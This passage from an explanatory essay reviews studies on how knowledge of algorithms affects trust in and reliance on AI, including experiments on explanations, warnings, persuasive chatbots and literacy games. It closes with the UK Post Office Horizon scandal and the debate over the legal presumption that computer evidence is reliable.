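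*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for a curve in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

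The researchers expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, and those with a little to think they understood it better than they did. People with a lot would know when to check its advice. The results roughly followed this pattern:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
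| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The figures are the estimated chances that someone would change an answer after getting advice from AI. They measure reliance rather than trust. The overall figures combine good advice with bad, so a participant who followed AI more often did not necessarily make more mistakes.

The fall at the upper end applies to relatively few people. In the equation behind the last row, estimated reliance on AI peaks at a background score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people estimated reliance only rose with background. The simple averages, which did not control for education or country, peaked earlier, close to the middle of the sample.

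This is also weak evidence about tested knowledge. The two quiz questions made up only one fifth of the combined score, because they were so hard that just 25 people answered both completely correctly. The rest came from what people had heard about AI, their programming experience, and whether they had used certain applications and recognised them as AI. Quiz scores alone did show a curve, but two questions cannot distinguish many levels of knowledge.

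In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to a more experienced group, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who learn about AI as part of their training. The cadets were less prone to follow or reject AI too readily than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But cadets also get military training and expect to use such systems in combat, and they took part in 2025, at least two years after the public did. Any of these differences could have made them better at the task.

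### Comparing the results

The table sorts the main results by how researchers measured knowledge, what they asked about and what the algorithm did.

| Source | Measure of knowledge | Outcome | Task and stakes | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, Study 2 | AI test | Willingness to use | Student essays and poems, moderate stakes | Wanted it less |
| Tully and colleagues, Study 7 | AI test | Preference for AI over a person | Distinctly human tasks, mixed stakes | Wanted it less |
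| Tully and colleagues, Study 7 | AI test | Preference for AI over a person | Calculation, checking and analysis, mixed stakes | Wanted it more |
| Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues | Statistics test | Trust | Courts, hiring, medical care, high stakes | Trusted it less |
| Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues | Statistics test | Trust | Restaurants, music, news, low stakes | Trusted it more |
| Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues | Self-rating | Trust | All of these scenarios | Trusted it more |
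| Alruwaili and colleagues | Self-rating | Confidence in AI's abilities | Decisions and recall, no specific stakes | Had more confidence |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rating | Trust in competence | A fictional budget, no personal stakes | Trusted it less |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rating | Reliance | A fictional budget, no personal stakes | Relied on it more |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly self-reports, partly a quiz | Reliance | Identifying aircraft, high stakes in the story | Relied on it more, then less |

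In studies that tested people's knowledge of algorithms, those who knew more distinguished more sharply between tasks. They were more willing to accept an algorithm that analysed data or picked a restaurant, and less willing to accept one that wrote an editorial or advised a court. In studies that asked people to rate their own knowledge, those who claimed to know more mostly trusted algorithms more, whatever the task, with the flood experiment as the exception.

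It is less clear whether people who know more respond to the stakes or to the kind of task. Courts and hiring involve high stakes, and many people also think they require human judgement. Choosing a restaurant from a list of preferences involves neither. The kind of task may matter more, since people with higher scores were keener on AI for a group of tasks that included analysing medical results. Self-driving cars could help settle the question, because a braking mistake can kill someone but few people think braking needs a sense of humour or a set of beliefs. If people who understand statistics trusted the braking software more than others did, the kind of task would be the better explanation.

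Other studies support the idea that different kinds of knowledge affect trust differently. Haritz and colleagues describe one in which people with more digital literacy trusted medical AI more, while those with more AI literacy trusted it less. They also cite a survey in the United States, Spain and Chile which found that AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only indirectly, through people's attitudes to AI.

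An overall trust rating may also hide what people think. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, measured three kinds of trust separately by asking 270 American Reddit users whether an AI assistant seemed competent, principled and concerned for their interests. The assistant displayed either one function or three. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy noticed the difference more, but displaying more functions did not reliably raise any of the three kinds of trust. Knowledge may help people see what a system does without making them trust it more or less. The researchers also conclude that the effect of AI knowledge has no consistent direction in earlier work.

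### Education, income, use and careless answers

None of these studies changed how much people knew about AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the results. Income and education clearly matter in the comparison of countries. A country with twice another's AI talent score was about 6 percentage points less receptive to AI. The difference fell to less than 4 points after Tully and colleagues controlled for a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy. When they included the three parts of the index separately, countries with more years of schooling were also less receptive.

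Among individuals, income is a less likely explanation because it was unrelated to AI literacy in Study 3. Education is harder to rule out. It varied little among the undergraduates in Study 2, but the studies of other adults did not report a separate control for it. The closest control was a quiz on history, biology, geography and literature in Study 3. People who scored higher on the quiz also tended to score higher on the AI literacy test (a correlation of 0.51) and to use AI less. AI literacy still predicted lower use after the researchers controlled for quiz scores, so general knowledge did not fully explain the link.

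How often people use AI can distort self-ratings in particular. In the flood experiment, the more often people used chatbots, the more they trusted the assistant. Someone who likes AI will use it more and so feel more familiar with it, which would link familiarity to trust even if familiarity had no effect. Use can also distort test scores, but in Study 3 this distortion should have worked against the result, because people who used AI often had more chances to learn about it.

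Careless answers are another possible explanation, especially in online surveys that pay people to take part. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on any test and give ratings that average near the middle of the scale. Careless respondents will therefore look unusually keen on AI for any task that most attentive people would rather give to a human, perhaps writing an editorial, and unusually reluctant for any task that most would rather give to AI, perhaps scaling up a recipe. This could produce a reversal like the one in Study 7 without any difference in how magical people found AI. It could also explain why people with low scores in statistics distinguished so little between restaurants and courts.

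Tully and colleagues removed many careless participants, for example by asking how many of a dozen eggs are left after someone uses four in an omelette. But a person can answer that correctly and then rush through the next 50 questions. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed a harder check near the end, although the result was still significant without them.

The tests may also partly measure scepticism about AI. One question asks where AI typically excels, and counts "pattern recognition" as right and "creativity" as wrong. Someone who thinks AI is highly creative loses a mark, and will probably also be keener to have it write a funny story. To address this overlap, the researchers analysed questions about limits and ethics separately from technical ones. On the 25-question test, higher scores on each set predicted lower receptivity about equally well (correlations of about −0.18). On the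 17-question test, which includes the question about creativity, the link was weaker for technical questions (−0.06) than for those about limits and ethics (−0.10).

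## What explanations, warnings and lessons change

According to the fourth proposition, people judge algorithms as they do because they lack knowledge. Comparing people who know more with people who know less cannot show whether this is true, because the two groups also differ in other ways. A better test is to give randomly chosen people an explanation, a warning or a lesson, and see whether they then judge algorithms differently from people who received none.

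Explanations, warnings and lessons could change what people know, how much they trust an algorithm, how much they rely on it, or how much attention they pay to whether it is fair. A change in one does not guarantee a change in the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

### Lower trust and better judgement

Many warnings and lessons are meant to make people more sceptical of algorithms. Lower trust is not always an improvement, though, because someone can trust an algorithm less and also become worse at judging its output.

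Suppose Karin, the bookkeeper, asks a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. At first she accepts 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones. The table compares two lessons she might take.

| | Before any lesson | After a lesson that makes her suspicious of everything | After a lesson that teaches her to spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (of 80) | 72 | 48 | 72 |
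| Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Answers she judges correctly (of 100) | 74 | 56 | 86 |

The lesson in suspicion lowers her trust more. She accepts only 60 answers after it, compared with 78 after the lesson in spotting errors, but she judges answers less well than she did before. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would see a fall from 18 to 12 and might recommend the lesson to everyone.

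General suspicion can still make sense when mistakes are dangerous. Karin rejects 24 more right answers to reject 6 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad for her as rejecting a right one. That may be true of medicine doses, but probably not of recipes.

Researchers call the better outcome "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance. According to the review, people can do well with an accurate system by accepting everything it suggests, which takes no judgement.

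### Explanations

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, shows how easily more reliance on an AI can be mistaken for better reliance. Participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall advice, while the others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data the AI had used, an explanation, or both. People followed correct advice or overruled incorrect advice in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone, 63.9% with an added explanation and 66.9% with both additions.

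The people who saw more were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They just followed the AI more often, which paid off because it was usually right. If someone follows a share *p* of the advice without any idea which of it is correct, the share of cases she handles well is:

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

Someone who followed 74% of the advice would score 62%, and someone who followed 84% would score 67%, so following the advice ten percentage points more often is enough to produce an improvement like the one in the experiment. Someone who followed all the advice would score 75%, more than any of the groups did.

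In an experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions more, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Clickable sources, by contrast, made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. The paper reviews other research that suggests a reason: explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

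If a chatbot tells Karin that a tax return is due on 31 January and adds a paragraph explaining tax years, the explanation may reassure her without helping her check the date. A link to the tax office's website would let her check it in a minute. She needs very little knowledge of algorithms to use the link, which counts against the fourth proposition. Part of her difficulty was having nothing to check the answer against.

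#### Who gains from an explanation

Knowledge seems to affect what people get out of explanations. *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency*, the experiment with 240 users of a fictitious short-video platform, crossed three factors: whether the platform explained its recommendations, whether users could control them, and whether users had high or low algorithmic literacy. Explanations and controls each made the platform seem more transparent and legitimate, and made users more satisfied with it.

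Literacy made a significant difference only when the platform offered at least one of the two features. The researchers describe this as a new digital divide in who benefits from transparency, which implies that more literate users gained more. But the published summary does not break the gains down by group and feature, so it doesn't show whether, for example, less literate users gained from the controls but not from the explanations.

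The result fits the idea that people need literacy to use information, and that literacy has little effect when there is no information to use. It also makes the fourth proposition look incomplete, because teaching users would have changed little on a platform that gave them no information. However, all three outcomes were users' opinions of the platform. A user can find a platform more transparent after reading a false explanation, so the experiment cannot show that literate users judged the platform's recommendations better.

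#### Explanations and performance

In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), 227 people used an online dating site that gave them a detailed explanation of its matching algorithm, a short one or none. Detailed explanations increased trust when the site did better or worse than people expected. Short explanations worked better when it did about as well as they expected. Surprising results may make people want to know why they got them, while people who get the matches they expected have little reason to read a long explanation.

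So how much explanation people wanted depended on how well the site had performed. It is a little worrying that a detailed explanation raised trust in a site that had just disappointed its users. The site may have had a good reason for the poor matches, but a company could also use long explanations to keep the trust of users who would be right to leave.

#### Showing people a system's limitations

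In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a system slightly more after seeing how it fails. They asked 418 British people to assess an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before they began, one group saw no examples of its predictions. Three groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same patch of skin.

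Each person then rated 15 predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was about 0.73 among people who had learned about the limitations and about 0.71 among those who had seen the same mix of confident and unconfident predictions but heard nothing about distorted photographs. This is the fairest comparison, and the difference could be due to chance. Average trust was lower, at about 0.67, among people who had seen no examples. Those who learned about the limitations may have trusted the predictions more than this group because they took the admission as a sign of honesty, but having seen examples could also explain the difference.

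The calibration of people's trust, the main outcome, did not improve over the 15 cases. Nobody told them which predictions were right, so they could only go by how convincing each one looked.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust in individual predictions was, and the information they received beforehand accounted for about 3% more. Some of that 31% probably comes from how calibration is calculated. A person who rates every prediction at 0.7 will look well calibrated if 70% of the predictions are right and badly calibrated if half are, even though her ratings are the same. The sets of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

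Most people outside experiments get much less information than these participants did. *Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 cues that six large social media platforms use to disclose or explain a decision, or to let users respond to it. Users could often read and understand the cues, but could seldom check whether they were true or challenge the decision, especially when it concerned recommendations and ranking. Even users who know a lot about algorithms have to take such explanations on trust.

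### Warnings

Chatbots usually come with a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better for people who seek health information from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example from a health conversation, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on topics from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

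The cards lowered trust in LLMs from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a standardised difference of −0.45. About two thirds of the people who had not read the cards trusted LLMs more than the average person who had. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Some participants also read why the risks arise, for example that LLMs produce text by probability and that it is hard to trace where their statements come from, but this made no clear further difference to trust.

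That last result matters for the fourth proposition because courses on AI usually teach how a system works. Here, that explanation added little to a plain description of what could go wrong.

#### Trust fell, but confidence did not rise

The researchers had also expected the warnings to help people decide when to use an LLM. Participants who read the cards rated their confidence in making that decision at 3.85 on average, compared with 3.97 among those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

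The effect depended on how much participants knew about LLMs, as measured by two test questions at the start. Those who scored higher were more confident with the cards than without them, while those who scored lower gained no confidence and lost more trust than the higher scorers. The evidence is fairly strong for the difference in confidence but weaker for the one in trust. The researchers checked at least ten such differences, so even if none were real, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one looking as strong as the trust result.

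Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted LLMs most and were most confident that they knew when to use them. This is some of the better evidence for the third proposition, that people with low literacy assume the output is right, but it comes from two questions and 116 people. The warnings brought the trust of those who knew least closer to that of people who knew more.

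However, confidence is a doubtful measure of judgement. Nobody checked whether participants chose well between an LLM and another source, so the high scorers may have gained confidence without choosing better. If the low scorers had been overconfident, losing confidence would have been an improvement.

Participants' written comments suggest that they lacked a specific way to check information. Many said that people should be careful, and one wrote that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues call this "caution without clear action". This caution resembles Karin's lesson in suspicion, though the comments cannot show whether people would have turned down good advice.

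The warnings did make people more selective in one respect. Compared with those who saw only the disclaimer, people who read the cards leaned more toward ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment. They still preferred an LLM for company when lonely. This could be sensible, because a wrong fact does less harm in a chat about loneliness than in an answer about insulin. But the cards were mostly about health information, so people may not have considered how a chatbot's company could harm them.

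Only the groups with cards had to rate the importance of each risk and write about it shortly before the questions on trust, so they may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

#### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

A warning can also change how much a chatbot persuades people while barely affecting their general trust in AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political subject, such as building denser housing, and then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some first read a few sentences warning that LLMs can sound confident and still be wrong, that they may present only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

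The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The absolute reduction was modest: 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, because the chatbots did not move opinions very far even without the warning. Telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

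In the experiments with flattering chatbots described earlier, people who thought they were reading an AI's opinion trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Here, the chatbot swayed people less even though their trust in it hardly changed. Together, these results suggest that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to how much an algorithm influences people.

The difference may be due to the kind of information people were given. A label identifies the source of a reply as an AI, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described what someone might be using the AI for. Lee and See would call this knowledge of purpose, and a person can use it without knowing anything about how an LLM works. If this explanation is right, the fourth proposition needs to specify which knowledge people lack. The warning was only a few sentences long, and the researchers did not test whether people had learned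 anything from it.

The warning may not have improved anyone's judgement. The questions had no correct answers, so a person who changed her mind less was not necessarily closer to the truth. Every chatbot was also trying to persuade, so the experiments do not show whether warned participants would have resisted balanced information just as much. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether such warnings also make people resist accurate or helpful persuasion.

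### Lessons

A lesson on a similar subject did make people resist helpful persuasion. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game called LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes and in which the player is an LLM in training. It has three stages:

1. The player predicts the next piece of a text, as an LLM does when it learns from large amounts of writing.
2. She answers questions by imitating sample answers.
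3. She chooses between two acceptable answers, and earns a higher score for the one that people are supposed to prefer.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then used a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money from them for no particular reason, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels. Participants didn't spend any real money.

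People who had played the game rated their own AI literacy higher than those who had watched the video, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their odds of complying with the chatbot were 42% lower. Among those who watched the video, 32% paid the chatbot that asked for money without a cause. A 42% reduction in the odds would lower that rate to about 22%. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

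Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among people who played the game, and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group, who watched the history video. The difference between the two falls was not significant, so the results don't show that learning how LLMs work lowered trust. Both lessons mentioned AI's limitations, which may be enough to lower trust for a while.

#### Why the game worked

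Fan and colleagues found that neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted who gave in to chatbots, and neither explained the effect of the game. This is weak evidence against the fourth proposition. If people give in because they lack knowledge, those who learned most from the game should have resisted best, but people's ratings of their own knowledge may not reflect what they learned.

Players of the game also wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details. This material on persuasion may have worked much like Orchinik and Rand's warning. Testing the game without it would show whether learning how LLMs are trained protects people.

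Players were less likely to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance that does not distinguish manipulation from a legitimate request. They also see signs that players could tell the two apart. Among those who gave money, players gave more to the charity than video watchers did (an average of $72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who gave nothing, and because the game affected who gave, the givers in the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

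#### A lesson about one's own data

An earlier experiment, run in October 2019, measured attitudes to algorithms more broadly. The 386 participants, all American Instagram users, saw an infographic about either how social media algorithms work or trends in social media. Half also looked up the list of interests that Instagram had assigned to them for advertising, and the rest described five posts. All participants rated nine statements, such as "Algorithms are helpful to me" and "Algorithms are fair", before and after these tasks.

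The average attitude barely changed, from 3.11 to 3.10 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only people who were especially confident with technology changed consistently, and by less than half a point. They became more negative if they had both read about algorithms and seen their own list of interests, and more positive if they had only read about algorithms.

Among people who looked up Instagram's list of their interests, those who thought it was accurate came to think better of algorithms. This is close to judging by performance, and it happened during a lesson designed to make people think more critically about algorithms.

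#### What schools teach

Haritz and colleagues argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit aim of teaching about machine learning. Current teaching materials seem poorly suited to that. In a review they cite of 126 school activities, almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a program on labelled examples) had students use a system without seeing the algorithm, press buttons, or use a ready-made model. A student can train a program to tell cats from dogs this way without understanding why it mistakes a fox for a dog.

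A second review covered 133 activities and found that only about 3%, or roughly four, combined a technical and a social view of the same algorithm. In the others, a student might learn how a program sorts loan applicants in one lesson and hear that algorithms can discriminate in another, without working out how the sorting can lead to discrimination.

### Knowing more and doing less

Even people who understand algorithms may not act on what they know. *When knowing more means doing less*, the survey of 348 young Americans, found that those who knew more about algorithms thought social media content less reliable but were less inclined to correct misinformation. The survey measured trust in content and intentions to act. It measured knowledge with an extended version of the 13-statement rating scale described earlier, so the "knowledgeable" participants were people who rated their own awareness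 highly. Most of the sample did, with an average of 3.99 out of 5.

The survey also links knowledge to less interest in seeking out opposing views, but this evidence is weaker. The simple correlation was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The link was significant only in a structural equation model, where it was mediated mainly by people's sense that social media showed them few different perspectives.

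The proposed explanation, algorithmic cynicism, builds on research about privacy. Many people say they worry about their personal data but do little to protect it, and some researchers think this is because they feel they have no say in what companies do. Similarly, someone who learns that a platform promotes whatever keeps people watching may decide that one more comment under a false post won't change anything.

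But she may also have a better reason to keep quiet. Platforms often treat a comment as a sign of interest, so if she knows this, she might not reply to a false post in case her reply spreads it further. She would then score low on the survey's measure of corrective action, which included commenting to warn others, because she was using her knowledge. Or she might look for other views in newspapers, which the survey would miss because it covered only what she would do on social media. The survey did not measure cynicism, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

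Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, found nearly the opposite among 951 people aged 18 to 45. People who were more aware of algorithms did more to counteract algorithmic filtering and had more positive attitudes to algorithms. Heavy users of social media were more aware, whereas heavy users among the young Americans were less aware.

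The two surveys covered different kinds of action. Changing one's own feed brings a personal benefit, and the user can soon see whether it worked. Correcting a stranger's post takes effort, may start a quarrel, and mostly helps other people. Knowledge could therefore encourage users to change their feeds but discourage them from correcting posts. The surveys also came from different countries and used volunteers recruited online, and neither can show that awareness caused the behaviour.

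If cynicism is part of the explanation, it is a problem for the claim about low literacy, because a user who never complains that her feed is unfair may have thought about it and concluded that nobody at the company would listen. Teaching her more about algorithms would not help much, but giving her someone to complain to might.

### Attention to fairness

None of the experiments on these explanations, warnings and lessons measured attention to fairness as the main outcome, though some included related questions. The Instagram experiment included the statement "Algorithms are fair" but averaged responses to it with those to eight other statements, so a person who came to think algorithms less fair and more helpful could have shown no change. Fan and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbots' equity along with four other ethical qualities. The clear differences they reported were in truthfulness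 and social responsibility, which players rated higher for the hotel chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues adapted an example of a biased reply for their cards. A user says she and her partner are thinking of starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. The questions that followed were about trust and confidence, so the study cannot show whether the example made people more alert to bias. One participant said inappropriate assumptions were users' fault for "not telling the AI ahead of time", much as some people in India blamed themselves when an app failed them. Another objected that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong".

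A fall in trust is not a reliable measure of attention to fairness. A person may trust a chatbot less because it invents facts, without considering whether it treats some groups worse than others. Another may become more concerned about fairness but still trust a system that treats people equally.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, discussed earlier, measured fairness directly. Mechanical Turk workers who saw unequal error rates rated the algorithm as less fair. The drop was larger when the description of the algorithm was more transparent, and also when the company had outsourced the algorithm's development. All the workers had seen a table of error rates and passed a quiz on it, so they already knew about any bias. The more transparent description seems to have made them count it more heavily.

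This gives some support to the idea that information makes people give more weight to fairness. But the workers learned about one particular algorithm rather than how algorithms work in general. The researchers also asked them directly how fair the algorithm was, so the study doesn't show whether they would have thought of fairness themselves.

A direct test of the fourth proposition would combine steps that these experiments took separately. Researchers could teach a random half of their participants how loan software works and how its mistakes can fall more heavily on one group, then test what both halves know. A week later, all participants would choose between two banks' systems, one more accurate and the other with wrongful refusals spread more evenly across groups, and explain their choice before anyone mentioned fairness. If people overlook fairness because they lack knowledge, those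 who took the lesson should choose the more even system more often and cite that evenness as a reason, and the difference should be greatest among people who knew least at the start. If they only became warier of both systems, the lesson would have lowered their trust without changing what they look for in an algorithm.

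## Who is harmed and who is responsible when output goes unquestioned

Nadia, the hypothetical loan applicant, would have repaid her loan, but the bank's software refused her. If she assumes the software was right, or blames herself for filling in the form badly, as some people in India did when an app failed them, she won't complain. The bank then has no reason to look at her case again. It sees satisfied borrowers and uses the same software on the next thousand applicants, so other people are wrongly refused loans too.

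### How a mistake disappears from the figures

The bank's software wrongly refuses 25 of the 250 good applicants in group A and 45 of the 250 in group B. Suppose the bank measures the software's performance by counting loans, satisfied borrowers and complaints. Suppose 90% of borrowers are satisfied, one in ten wrongly refused applicants suspects a mistake, and half of those complain. The table compares this software with a version that makes the same number of mistakes but spreads them evenly between the groups.

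| Per 1,000 applicants | Uneven software | Even software |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 460 | 460 |
| Satisfied borrowers | 414 | 414 |
| Complaints about wrongful refusals, on average | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Good applicants refused in group A | 25 | 35 |
| Good applicants refused in group B | 45 | 35 |

The three figures the bank collects are the same for both versions. Sorting the complaints by group would hardly help, because the uneven software leads to an average of only one more complaint from group B (2.25) than from group A (1.25). If good applicants in group B complained half as often, perhaps because they were used to being refused, they would make fewer complaints than those in group A despite being treated worse.

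If the bank also surveyed the 540 people it refused, it could easily attribute their low ratings to disappointment, since 470 of them would not have repaid.

Usage figures have similar limits. People may keep using a system because their job requires it or because they have no alternative.

These figures reflect some failures. If YouTube offered Karin motor racing every evening, she would watch less, and YouTube would notice. A company that relies on such figures therefore learns about poor performance much sooner than about unfairness. It may conclude that its users don't care about fairness, even though it measured nothing that could show whether they do.

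The bank has better evidence in its repayment records, which show that group A's borrowers default more often than group B's. But somebody at the bank has to decide to compare the two groups.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, many local post offices are run by subpostmasters, who are responsible for their branch's money. From the late 1990s, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls, where a branch appeared to hold less money than it should. For example, if software counted a £500 delivery of cash twice, the accounts would show £1,000, and a subpostmaster with only £500 in the till would seem to have lost or stolen the rest.

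The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters over such shortfalls. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 wrongful convictions. The lower figure probably leaves out cases brought by other prosecutors.

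There were only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Most of the 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996, which means the rate before Horizon was even lower.

A subpostmaster who knew only about her own branch could not see this rise, just as Nadia cannot see the bank's refusal rates. The Post Office was much better placed to notice it. Such a large rise in apparent dishonesty after a change of software is a good reason to check the software. But someone who already trusts the software may read the rise as proof that it is catching thieves who previously went undetected.

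Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes consequences that included imprisonment, bankruptcy, family breakdown, homelessness and at least seven deaths by suicide. Horizon's unreliability was established in court only in 2019, in a case brought by a group of subpostmasters. Legal costs and payments to the investors who funded the claims took a large part of the group's settlement. Courts then began to overturn convictions, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash the rest.

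#### How the burden of proof moved

English law was once more cautious about computer evidence. Under section 69 of a 1984 Act, anyone who wanted to use a computer document as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

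Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended it. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this simply as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

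Suppose the Post Office charges a subpostmaster over a £3,000 shortfall. Under the old rule, it would have had to show that Horizon was working properly before it could use the accounts as evidence. Under the presumption, it has to prove this only if the subpostmaster first shows that Horizon may have been faulty.

A wrongly accused subpostmaster knows that she didn't take the money, but evidence of a software fault is more likely to be in records held by the Post Office or Fujitsu. Solicitors Journal says the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about the system to the subpostmasters it prosecuted, which denied them the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, a supporter of reform said that lone defendants cannot take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims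 and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

Solicitors Journal calls the change in the law "fatal" for the subpostmasters, although the effect of the presumption is hard to separate from that of the missing evidence. The Post Office long maintained that Horizon was "robust", and some courts might have accepted this under the old rule too. But the old rule would at least have required the Post Office to support its claim before the subpostmaster had to disprove it.

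#### Believers with lawyers and computer experts

The Post Office, a state-owned corporation with lawyers and a large technology supplier, relied on Horizon, and so did courts with experienced judges. Low personal literacy therefore does not fully explain why output goes unquestioned. Under the presumption, courts had to start by trusting the computer, however much a judge knew about software.

Some of the people involved may not have believed the output. Hyde writes that the computer evidence was "known to be flawed". Someone who knows about a fault and says nothing is concealing it rather than trusting a machine too much, and a course on algorithms would not prevent that.

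The case is also unusual because the people harmed usually suspect nothing. The subpostmasters who went to court questioned the computer's output, but they had trouble getting an institution to accept their word or their evidence over it.

#### Reform by late 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud detection results, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

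On 10 March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament records that the amendment would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti, the amendment's sponsor, withdrew it after the government indicated that it preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

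The main argument against abolition is that almost all criminal cases involve computer evidence, so requiring proof that every computer worked could cause long delays. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Kidron, another member of the Lords, saw the pervasiveness of such evidence as a reason for abolition, asking, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?" Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited France, Germany and India as countries with stricter requirements whose criminal courts still function. The March amendment would also have partly met the objection by requiring no proof for evidence that nobody disputed.

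The bill became law without the amendment. According to its *Minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met on 1 May and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. It approved draft rules meant to help courts comply with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence. Ministers were to consult the Lords who had taken part in the debate.

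The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October but did not amend the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore survived both the new Act and the October rules. If adopted, the draft rules may make it easier to challenge a computer's output without removing the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot complained in March that the government's approach "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

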